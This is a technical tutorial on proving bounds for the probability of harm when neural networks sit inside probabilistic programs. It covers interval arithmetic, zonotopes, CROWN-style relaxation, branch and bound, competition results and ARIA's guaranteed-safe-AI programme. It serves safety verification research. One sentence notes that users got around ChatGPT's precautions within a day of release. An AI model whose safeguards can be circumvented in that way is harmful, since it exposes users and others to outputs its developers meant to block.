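# Propagating certified bounds through neural networks embedded in generative programs

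## What it means to bound a probability of harm through a neural network

A probabilistic program draws random values and computes with them, so it describes a distribution of outcomes. Engineers and scientists use such programs to model uncertain situations like traffic at a crossing or the spread of an epidemic. Some of the steps may be neural networks, such as a controller that sets a car's speed or a classifier that interprets its camera images. The harm probability is the probability that a run of the program ends in an outcome that a specification forbids. Calculating it exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers in formal verification compute a lower and an upper bound and prove that the true value lies between them.

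### Programs, traces and the integral behind the number

Besides the ordinary operations, a probabilistic program can draw a random value and weight a run by how well it fits observed data. Branching matters more than usual because the random draws can decide which branch runs. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) uses a small language with these operations, in which every draw is uniform between 0 and 1. A program can still draw from any other distribution on the real line by applying the inverse of that distribution's cumulative distribution function to a uniform draw. Each run starts with a weight of 1, which the program multiplies by the probability density of each observed value.

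The main example is a lost pedestrian who starts between 0 and 3 km from home and walks random distances of up to 1 km in random directions until reaching home. A step counter then shows 1.1 km, with a measurement error whose standard deviation is 0.1 km. The task is to infer where the walk began. One possible run uses the draws 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The first puts the start at 0.3 km. The next two move the pedestrian 0.2 km away from home, and the last two move the pedestrian 0.7 km back towards it, far enough to reach it. The total distance is 0.9 km, two standard deviations below the reading, so the run gets a weight of about 0.54, compared with about 3.99 for a run of exactly 1.1 km.

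The list of draws is the trace of the run. Once the trace is fixed, nothing random remains: the program returns one value with one weight. A probability is therefore an integral over traces. Write $w(s)$ for the weight of trace $s$, $T$ for the set of all traces on which the program finishes, and $H$ for those that end in harm. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = \frac{\int_H w(s)\,ds}{\int_T w(s)\,ds}.$$

Traces can differ in length, as the pedestrian's do, so each integral is a sum with one term for traces with a single draw, one for traces with two draws, and so on. The denominator is the normalising constant, which corrects for observations changing the total weight. If a program has no observations and always finishes, the denominator is 1 and the harm probability is the volume of $H$.

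### A network as a step in the program

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a graph of operations on real numbers. Most of these operations are affine steps or activation steps. An affine step multiplies its inputs by constants, adds the results and adds a further constant. An activation step then applies a nonlinear function to the result. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $\max(0, z)$. A network of affine steps and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is an affine function within each one. Classifiers often end with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

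Such a network has no loops of unknown length. Even a recurrent network, which processes a sequence item by item, unrolls into a fixed graph once the length of the input is known. The surrounding program does have such loops, because the number of times the pedestrian changes direction depends on the random draws. The network is difficult because it can have so many pieces, since $k$ ReLUs allow up to $2^k$ combinations of on and off.

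A very small example is enough to follow what happens to a bound. Two sensors measure the same quantity, and their readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. A network with two ReLUs computes their disagreement, and the program reports harm when the disagreement is large:

```
x1 = draw uniform(0, 1)
x2 = draw uniform(0, 1)
g  = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1)
if g >= 0.75 then harm else safe
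```

At most one of the two ReLUs is on at a time, so $g$ equals $|x_1 - x_2|$. A trace is a point in the unit square, and every weight is 1. The harmful traces fill two triangles in opposite corners, each with legs of length 0.25, so the probability of harm is their total area, $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25^2 = 0.0625$. This example is useful because it has an exact answer to compare with, which real problems lack.

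### Proved limits and estimated ones

The easy way to estimate the harm probability of 0.0625 is to run the program many times and count the runs that end in harm. Suppose that 625 of 10,000 runs do. The Clopper–Pearson method turns that count into an interval by keeping every probability under which the count would not be too surprising. At 95% confidence, the interval is roughly 0.058 to 0.067. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for evaluating reinforcement-learning policies from the outside, uses this method because the textbook interval based on the normal curve too often excludes the true probability when that probability is close to 0 or 1, and one hopes that a harm probability is close to 0. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds for any number of runs if they are independent and come from the same distribution.

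The guarantee applies to the procedure, however. If many analysts repeat the experiment, up to one in twenty of them will get an interval that misses the true value, and they cannot tell from their data that this has happened. A certified bound has no such failure rate, because it is a lower or upper limit proved from the program, the network's weights and the input distribution. The two kinds of result are easily confused because people call both probabilistic. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals as separate types, and adds that testing and simulation, though still crucial, cannot give formal guarantees.

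Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue for accepting statistical estimates. Sampling needs no access to a model's weights, and it works on networks far too large for exact analysis. They cite a comparison on the ACAS Xu networks, small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, in which a sampling tool called RoMA came within 1% of the exact violation rate in under 16 minutes. Exact counting took hours and exceeded its 24-hour limit on slightly larger benchmarks. RoMA's speed is an advantage, but its accuracy is harder to generalize, because it can be checked only on networks small enough for exact counting and because RoMA relies on the assumption that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation. Levy and Perl concede that this assumption fails in some domains.

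Rarer harms are harder to bound by sampling. The aviation guideline that Levy and Perl present as a model allows a critical function such as flight control to fail with probability at most $10^{-9}$ per hour. An operator would need about three billion independent hours without a failure to support that figure at 95% confidence from operation alone. A proof requires no minimum number of operating hours, although it has difficulties of its own.

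A sampler can also appear to have converged when it has not. Beutner and colleagues ran two standard sampling algorithms, importance sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on the pedestrian program and got clearly different distributions for the starting point. Their certified bounds were tight enough to show that the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result, from the widely used system Pyro, was wrong, because it fell outside them.

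Some methods mix the two kinds of evidence. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits a verification problem according to whether particular ReLUs are on or off and proves linear bounds on the network for each part. It then computes the probability that a random input satisfies a set of linear inequalities, either by integration or by Monte Carlo sampling. With sampling, the final interval holds only at some confidence level, even though the linear bounds are proved.

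### Soundness, completeness and the gap

A method is sound if its bounds always contain the true value. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls a method sound only if its proofs are always valid, and "probably sound" if they are valid only with some preset probability. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because the interval from 0 to 1 is a sound bound on every probability, but that bound gives no information.

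The gap between the upper and lower bounds must be small enough to settle the decision at hand. If a regulator tolerates a harm probability of up to 0.1, an interval from 0.03 to 0.09 is enough to show that the sensor example meets the limit. If the limit is 0.07, that interval leaves the question open. A method is complete if, with enough computation, it can make the gap smaller than any positive number the analyst chooses. Beutner and colleagues prove completeness for their language, and Boetius and colleagues prove it for their network verifier, both under mild conditions.

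A complete algorithm can still be slow. Even for a single network with uniform inputs, computing the probability exactly is #P-complete, making it one of the hardest problems of counting solutions. Boetius and colleagues conclude that the general problem is at least as hard, but note that this doesn't settle which problems can be solved in practice.

Where a gap comes from is easiest to see in a recent method. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, cut the input space into boxes, that is, sets in which each coordinate ranges over its own interval. A bounding algorithm then sorts the boxes. On some it proves that every input is safe, on some that every input is unsafe, and on the rest it reaches no verdict. In terms of harm,

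$$\sum_{\text{unsafe boxes}} P(B) \;\le\; P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{safe boxes}} P(B).$$

The upper and lower bounds differ by the total probability of the boxes without a verdict, called the undecided mass. Every input in an unsafe box is harmful, so the probability of harm is at least the total probability of those boxes. Every input in a safe box is harmless, so the probability of harm is at most one minus the total probability of the safe boxes. Li and colleagues describe the probabilities of the boxes as independent, but the argument relies on the boxes not overlapping except along their faces.

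We can divide the unit square of sensor readings into four equal squares. In the two squares along the diagonal where the readings are equal, the disagreement never exceeds 0.5, so both squares are safe. Together they hold half of the probability. The other two each contain both harmful and harmless points. The harm probability is therefore between 0 and 0.5. These bounds are correct, but the upper bound is eight times the true value.

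Even this assumes that the analyst knows the exact range of $g$ on each square. Plain interval arithmetic, which bounds the two ReLU terms separately and then adds the limits, gives only an upper bound of 1 for $g$ on the safe squares. With that method, all four squares stay undecided and the gap is 1. The program, the network and the split of the inputs are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how one addition is bounded.

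### Why anyone wants such a bound

The strongest demand for such bounds has come from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

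"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated attempts to provoke failures are levels 4 and 5. A sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and level 10 adds only that the proof be short enough for people to read and check. The paper describes probabilistic programs as a promising way to write world models, and suggests that language models could do much of the writing. The AI system being examined may be a neural network, and the specification may also use neural networks to recognise things that are hard to define by hand.

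They argue that this is worth the trouble because testing depends on conditions that may not last. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably low on roads like those. But people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and then the estimate would no longer apply. Testers can also miss things. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of release.

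A proof about a world model is only as reliable as the model, and the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety argument rests on assumptions about the world and that a model at least makes them explicit. They add that the calculation can include the uncertainty about the model. If a model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, this guarantee falls to about 37% over a thousand steps. A tight bound through the network is thus one part of a safety case, and for long-running systems, errors in the model may limit the guarantee more than the bound does.

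The main public funding for the idea comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple started a programme to build the necessary tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million, but its plans have changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said the programme had stopped recruiting a team to develop specialised AI because general frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably supply many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects with £22 million. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple remains as an adviser.

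The plan still includes bounds on harm. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, gives an example specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, measured against what would happen if the system did nothing. The thesis also requires the programme's modelling languages to express neural networks, since the systems to be verified contain them. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that work on certificates for probabilistic systems continues, but lists a project on verifying neural networks by tensor methods among the closed projects. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its near-term demonstrations mostly involve proving software and hardware correct, and most of the techniques for propagating probabilities through networks come from university groups outside it.

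### Where the interval widens

How useful the result is to an analyst depends on how much each step of the calculation widens the interval. The sensor example showed two causes of widening, a coarse split and a loose bound on the network. A full program adds others. Its later steps may combine several network outputs that depend on the same draws, and a bound computed without accounting for that shared dependence allows combinations that can never occur. Observations put a second uncertain integral in the denominator. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of draws, so ten draws, each cut into ten intervals, make ten billion boxes. Beutner and colleagues, whose tool runs a program on intervals instead of single random values, say that it generally struggles with models that have many random values.

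The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Write the situation as a probabilistic program, fix the distribution of every draw, and state harm as a condition on the outcome.
2. Bound the network's output over a box of inputs.
3. Turn those bounds into probabilities, by splitting the boxes that remain undecided or, for a small enough ReLU network, by computing the probability exactly from its linear regions.
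4. Put the network back into the program and carry the bounds through the steps that follow, keeping track of which quantities depend on the same draws.
5. Deal with the places where a network output steers the run: it may select a branch, set the odds of a random choice, or supply the weight of an observation.
6. Widen the interval to allow for error in the assumed input distribution.
7. If the gap is still too large for the decision at hand, switch to a network that is easier to bound and go back to step 2.
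8. Check the finished bound, preferably with software other than the software that produced it.

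## Bounding a network's output over a box of inputs

The simplest part of the problem is to find two numbers that enclose every output one network can produce on one box of inputs. Finding the exact range of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so tools usually compute a wider range that certainly contains it. Most use bound propagation, which pushes limits on the input through the layers one at a time. The methods differ in how much information about the inputs they carry from layer to layer, and carrying more takes longer.

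### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method stores one interval per neuron. For an affine layer with weight matrix $W$ and constants $b$, let $W^+$ hold the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. If the layer's inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

$$W^+l + W^-u + b \quad\text{and}\quad W^+u + W^-l + b.$$

ReLU is nondecreasing, so it maps the interval $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

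In the sensor example, both readings range over [0, 1], so their difference $z = x_1 - x_2$ ranges over [−1, 1]. ReLU($z$) and ReLU($-z$) then each lie in [0, 1], and interval arithmetic puts their sum $g$ in [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1]. A sum of 2 would need $z$ to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second. Interval arithmetic cannot rule this out because it keeps only the range of each term and ignores that both depend on the same $z$. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the smallest case of this error, in which $x$ lies in [−1, 1] and interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ in [−2, 2].

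The error disappears on some smaller boxes. For example, where $x_1 \ge 0.5$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$, $z$ is never negative, so the second ReLU is always 0 and the interval result of [0, 1] is exact. A ReLU is "unstable" on a box if its input can take either sign, and unstable ReLUs cause most of the problems discussed below.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of how neurons depend on one another by writing each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared "noise symbols" $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \dots$, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. A neuron's limits are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute weights. Affine layers cause no error, because a weighted sum of such expressions has the same form.

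An unstable ReLU with input limits $l < 0 < u$ is not linear, so the method encloses it in a strip between two parallel lines:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = az + \tfrac{b}{2} + \tfrac{b}{2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad a = \frac{u}{u-l}, \quad b = \frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

The new symbol covers the height of the strip. For the sensors, $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_2$, so $z = 0.5\varepsilon_1 - 0.5\varepsilon_2$. Both $a$ and $b$ are 0.5, and the two terms become

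$$\text{ReLU}(z) = 0.25 + 0.25\varepsilon_1 - 0.25\varepsilon_2 + 0.25\varepsilon_3,$$
$$\text{ReLU}(-z) = 0.25 - 0.25\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\varepsilon_2 + 0.25\varepsilon_4.$$

In the sum, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ cancel. What remains is $0.5 + 0.25\varepsilon_3 + 0.25\varepsilon_4$, which has the range [0, 1], the correct answer.

A zonotope is not always tighter than an interval. Taken alone, the first term above has the range [−0.5, 1], although a ReLU's output cannot be negative. PyRAT, the tool that Lemesle and colleagues describe, therefore runs interval arithmetic alongside its other methods and intersects the results, which is sound because each result contains the true range. Zonotopes can also be slow to compute, because every unstable ReLU adds a symbol and the work at each layer grows with the number of symbols times the number of neurons. PyRAT can merge symbols to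 save time, but this loses some precision.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation also encloses each ReLU between two lines, but the lines need not be parallel. The best-known version is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For an unstable ReLU it uses

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

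CROWN works backwards from the output. To find a lower limit, it replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer by its lower line if the ReLU's weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the replacement until the function depends only on the network's inputs. Setting each input to the end of its interval that makes the function smaller then gives the minimum over the box. CROWN finds the limits $l$ and $u$ for each hidden neuron by the same procedure, treating that neuron as the output.

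For the sensors, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper lines are

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{z+1}{2}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(-z) \le \frac{1-z}{2}.$$

The upper lines add up to 1 because $z$ cancels. The lower lines add up to $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)z$, which is 0 if the two slopes are equal, so the method recovers the true range [0, 1]. If the slopes are 1 and 0 instead, the lower limit is −1, which is needlessly loose but still sound, as it is for any slopes between 0 and 1.

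Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) choose the slopes by gradient ascent in *Fast and Complete*, a version now called α-CROWN. Linear programming instead encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle and solves for the best limit. With the limits on the hidden neurons held fixed, the best slopes give the same answer as the linear program. But α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes that determine those hidden limits, so it can find a tighter limit on the output. It also runs on graphics processors (GPUs), where linear programming is hard to parallelise.

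The same approach works for smooth activations. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On an interval of negative inputs, the upper line is the chord between the endpoints and the lower line is a tangent. On an interval of positive inputs, the upper line is a tangent and the lower line is the chord. Even with the original CROWN, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

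### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation is exact on the sensor network partly by luck. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, analyse a network that differs from it by one sign, ReLU($x_1 + x_2$) + ReLU($x_1 - x_2$), also on the unit square. Its true maximum is 2, and interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 3. Their zonotope also gives 3, because the strip they draw around the second ReLU is twice as tall as it needs to be. With the strip described above, the zonotope gives 2.5, and so does linear relaxation. Optimising the slopes doesn't help, because the slopes affect only the lower lines.

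Branch and bound removes such errors by dividing the problem into parts and bounding each part separately. The upper limit for the whole box is the largest of the upper limits for the parts. One method splits an unstable ReLU into its two cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the network above equals $2x_1$, and otherwise it equals $x_1 + x_2$. Neither expression can exceed 2, so a single split gives the exact maximum. Another method splits the input box. Using four equal squares lowers the limit from 2.5 to 2.25, and each further halving of the sides halves the excess over the true maximum.

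ReLU splits are harder because each one adds a condition, such as $x_1 \ge x_2$, that ordinary bound propagation cannot use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add each condition to the quantity being minimised, with a non-negative multiplier β. Every choice of multipliers gives a sound bound, so gradient ascent can improve the bound by adjusting them. This made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions based on linear programming. Some combinations of splits contradict each other and leave a part with no inputs. Xu and colleagues showed that a verifier that never detects these contradictions may fail to reach an answer even after splitting every ReLU, so their verifier uses a linear-programming solver to check for them when necessary.

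An analyst can stop branch and bound at any time and still have a sound bound, which is the weakest bound among the parts examined so far, provided that those parts cover the box. The better kind of split depends mostly on the number of inputs. Splitting the input works well for a network with a few inputs but is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. It also produces boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute if the inputs are drawn independently, whereas ReLU splits leave parts with slanted faces.

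### Corners and Lipschitz constants

For some networks there is a quicker way. If no output decreases when any input increases, the network is monotone, and its range on a box follows from two evaluations:

$$f(l) \le f(x) \le f(u).$$

Here $l$ is the corner where every input is lowest, and $u$ is the corner where every input is highest. If the network decreases in some input, the analyst swaps that input's lowest and highest values. The resulting bounds are exact, apart from rounding.

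The rule fails badly without monotonicity. The sensor network returns 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so using only these two corners would imply that the sensors never disagree. On the smaller box where $x_1 \ge 0.5$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$, the network increases in $x_1$ and decreases in $x_2$, so its minimum is at (0.5, 0.5) and its maximum is at (1, 0). The outputs there are 0 and 1, which give the true range.

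A Lipschitz constant needs only one evaluation. It is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant on the box, $c$ is its centre and no point is further than $r$ from the centre, then

$$f(c) - Lr \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; f(c) + Lr.$$

The constant also holds on every smaller box inside the first, so it can serve for many boxes.

Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, explain how to bound $L$ from the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives. The calculation goes as follows:

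1. Propagate the box forwards to get limits on the input of every activation.
2. Turn those limits into a range for the activation's slope. A ReLU has slope 0 if it is always off, slope 1 if it is always on, and a slope somewhere in [0, 1] if it is unstable. A sigmoid is steepest at the point of its interval nearest zero.
3. Multiply the slope ranges and the weights together from the output back to the input, as in backpropagation, to get an interval for each partial derivative.
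4. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, add up the largest absolute values of the derivatives. The total is an upper bound on $L$ for a network with one output.

For the sensors, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $s_1 - s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. Both ReLUs are unstable on the unit square, so this derivative lies in [−1, 1], as does the derivative with respect to $x_2$, and therefore $L \le 2$. The output is 0 at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and no point is more than 0.5 away, so the output lies in [−1, 1]. The upper limit is exact, and intersecting with [0, 2] from interval arithmetic raises the lower limit to its exact value, 0.

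An older and simpler way to bound $L$ is to multiply the norms of the weight matrices, where each norm is the most that a layer can stretch a distance. For the sensors this gives 2 × 2 = 4, twice the true constant. The second layer doubles a distance only if both of its inputs rise together, but in this network whatever raises the input of one ReLU lowers that of the other. In a deep network such overestimates can multiply from layer to layer, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such bounds can be very loose. Calculating the exact constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis use zonotopes to tighten the interval calculation, and applied the method to image generators with convolutional layers.

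The intervals for the derivatives can also justify the corner rule. If the interval for a derivative contains no negative numbers, the network never decreases in that input. Developers can build monotonicity or a small Lipschitz constant into a network during training.

### What verifiers can do now

The best evidence on speed and scale comes from an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Tools run on rented machines of equal cost and must prove the condition or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 tools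 and 3,373 problems in the main track. In both years the best tools combined linear relaxation with branch and bound on GPUs.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods of Xu and Wang and their colleagues. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

A selection of benchmarks shows what the winner could handle:

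| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing from generated images | 4 | 203,000 | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Image generator and discriminator (cGAN) | 5 | 0.5–68 million | 17 minutes | 95% |
| Sentence classifier | 30 | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |
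| Vision transformer | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 62% |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | about 150,000 | 138 million | 20 minutes | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are among the smallest networks in the table, but they have thousands of inputs and more complicated nonlinearities than a ReLU. VGG-16 is the largest, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to vary. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result is hard to assess, because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere and the benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, the ones that might have exposed a false proof.

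The taxiing benchmark is the closest to a network inside a generative program. Its controller steers the aircraft using camera images, which an image generator produces from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for its surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with these four inputs, so it doesn't have to describe a set of images.

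These percentages do not carry over directly to harm probabilities. Many of the boxes are tiny. In the transformer problems, for example, each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A tight probability bound requires boxes that together cover nearly all of the input distribution. There is some evidence that this is possible for small systems. One benchmark requires proofs about controllers with two to six inputs over their whole bounded state space, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of its problems.

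The competition also had 50 problems on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone. The leading tools found a counterexample in every case, so an analyst shouldn't assume that an ordinary network satisfies the corner rule, even if the quantity it predicts ought to be monotone.

### Choosing a method and spotting a loose bound

Linear relaxation without splitting is a sensible first attempt. The competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It proved 120 of the 121 provable problems on a malware classifier, but only 54 of 139 on ACAS Xu. Overall, it proved 544 problems, compared with the winner's 1,982. These totals slightly understate how well the tool performs, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed problems that plain CROWN could prove.

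If the first attempt fails, the analyst can split the input box when the network has few inputs, or split on the ReLUs when it has many inputs. PyRAT follows roughly this policy. Interval arithmetic and Lipschitz constants are more useful when there are many small boxes and each must be bounded with little compute.

Bounding the quantity that the program uses, rather than each output separately, also helps. Lemesle and colleagues give the example of a condition $y_0 \le y_1$ on two outputs with zonotopes $y_0 = 3\varepsilon_0 + 2\varepsilon_1 - 2$ and $y_1 = \varepsilon_0 + 2\varepsilon_1$. The outputs range over [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], and these overlapping ranges don't show whether the condition holds. The difference $y_0 - y_1 = 2\varepsilon_0 - 2$ is never positive, so the condition does hold. PyRAT adds a final layer to the network to compute such differences.

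Sampling helps detect loose bounds, which may not look wrong. The analyst runs the network on random points in the box and notes the smallest and largest outputs. The true range is at least as wide as the sampled range and at most as wide as the certified one, so a large difference between the sampled and certified ranges suggests a loose bound. The sampled range can't replace the certified one, because the true range may be wider than the sample shows. One competition tool, SobolBox, treats the extremes it finds by search as limits, and it got two of the 21 cGAN problems wrong.

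Sampling also helps to decide whether to split a box or try a tighter bounding method. If the samples include both harmful and safe outputs, no bounding method can settle the box, so it has to be split. If every sample is safe but the certified range includes harmful values, a tighter method may be enough. This is the case for the two diagonal squares from the earlier four-way split. Interval arithmetic leaves them undecided, but linear relaxation gives an upper limit of exactly 0.5 on the disagreement there, which proves both squares safe. That reduces the gap between the bounds on the harm probability from 1 to 0.5 without further splitting.

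## Turning output bounds into probability bounds by splitting the input space

Splitting the sensor readings into four squares left a gap of 0.5 because two of the squares contain both harmful and safe points. We can narrow the gap by splitting those two squares again, and continuing until the undecided probability mass is small enough. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives the final version of an algorithm that does this for networks in general. Ordinary branch and bound looks for one verdict that holds on the whole input box, whereas this algorithm allows different verdicts on different parts and adds up the probabilities of the parts with the same verdict.

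### The algorithm

Let $s(x)$ be a score that is at least 0 exactly when input $x$ leads to harm. For the sensors, $s = g - 0.75$. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with a single box that covers the whole input space, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Take the undecided boxes with the largest probabilities, as many as the hardware can handle at once.
3. Bound $s$ on each of them with CROWN or another sound method.
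4. If the lower limit on $s$ is at least 0, the whole box is harmful, so add its probability to the lower bound. If the upper limit is below 0, the whole box is safe, so subtract its probability from the upper bound. Set these boxes aside.
5. Split each of the other boxes in two along one coordinate and return the halves to the undecided set.
6. Stop if the gap is small enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

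The method checks the most probable boxes first because deciding one of them tightens the probability bounds the most. This rule comes from FairSquare, a 2017 tool by Albarghouthi and others that checks whether a program's decisions are fair to different groups. FairSquare also adds up the probabilities of boxes, but it finds the boxes with a general-purpose logic solver, which is much slower than bound propagation.

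Step 5 does not specify which coordinate to split. The simplest rule is to cut the longest edge. Boetius and colleagues got better results by trying every coordinate, bounding the two halves with interval arithmetic, which takes little compute, and keeping the split that brings one half closest to being decided. A box may be infinitely long in some direction, as the initial box is when an input is Gaussian. The algorithm cuts such a box at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, so the unbounded part soon has almost no probability.

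### The sensor example on a grid

A uniform grid is a cruder way to split, but it makes the size of the gap easy to calculate. If we divide the unit square into $N$ columns and $N$ rows, then in a cell whose column and row numbers differ by $k \ge 1$, the disagreement between the sensors ranges from $(k-1)/N$ to $(k+1)/N$.

With $N = 10$, the two cells with $k = 9$ have disagreements from 0.8 to 1, so they are harmful. The four cells with $k = 8$ range from 0.7 to 0.9 and the six with $k = 7$ range from 0.6 to 0.8. These ten cells contain both harmful and safe points. Everywhere else the disagreement is at most 0.7, which is safe. Each cell has probability 0.01, so the harm probability lies between 0.02 and 0.12. Finer grids give tighter bounds around the true value of 0.0625:

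| $N$ | Cells | Harmful cells | Undecided cells | Bounds (rounded) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.020 to 0.120 | 1/10 |
| 30 | 900 | 42 | 30 | 0.0467 to 0.0800 | 1/30 |
| 90 | 8,100 | 462 | 90 | 0.0570 to 0.0681 | 1/90 |

The gap is exactly $1/N$ in all three rows, because $N$ cells are undecided and each has probability $1/N^2$. The same holds for every even $N$ that is not a multiple of four. For other $N$, the number of undecided cells differs from $N$ by at most two.

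Plain interval arithmetic is enough to get these results. Away from the diagonal, only one of the two ReLUs is on, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range. On the diagonal, it gives an upper limit of $2/N$, which is twice the true maximum but still far below 0.75. A tighter method halved the gap on the four-way split but would not help here, because the boundary between harm and safety crosses every undecided cell.

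Only the boundary cells need further splitting, so bounding every cell of a fine grid is mostly wasted work. Suppose the analyst bounds the 100 cells of the first grid and then cuts only the ten undecided ones into nine parts each. Of the 90 new cells, 30 are undecided. Cutting those the same way gives 270 more cells and the same bounds as the finest grid, after bounding 460 cells in total instead of 8,100.

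### Why more inputs cost so much

With two inputs, the boundary is a line that crosses about $N$ of the $N^2$ cells. With three, it is a surface that crosses about $N^2$ of the $N^3$ cells. With $d$ inputs, it crosses a number of cells proportional to $N^{d-1}$, out of $N^d$. If the inputs are uniform, the undecided mass is still proportional to $1/N$, but it is spread over far more cells as $d$ grows. Halving the gap takes about twice as many undecided cells with two inputs, 16 times as many with five and 256 times as many with nine. If the gap is $1/N$, reducing it to 0.01 leaves about 100 undecided cells with two inputs, $10^8$ with five and $10^{16}$ with nine.

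This is roughly the worst case. An input that has no influence on harm never needs splitting, so a network with nine inputs may behave like one with three or four. The boundary also adds to the gap only in proportion to the probability of the inputs around it, so the algorithm may never need to examine a complicated boundary among very improbable inputs.

### Soundness and convergence

A box leaves the undecided set only when its verdict has been proved, so the probability bounds are correct after every round and never get looser.

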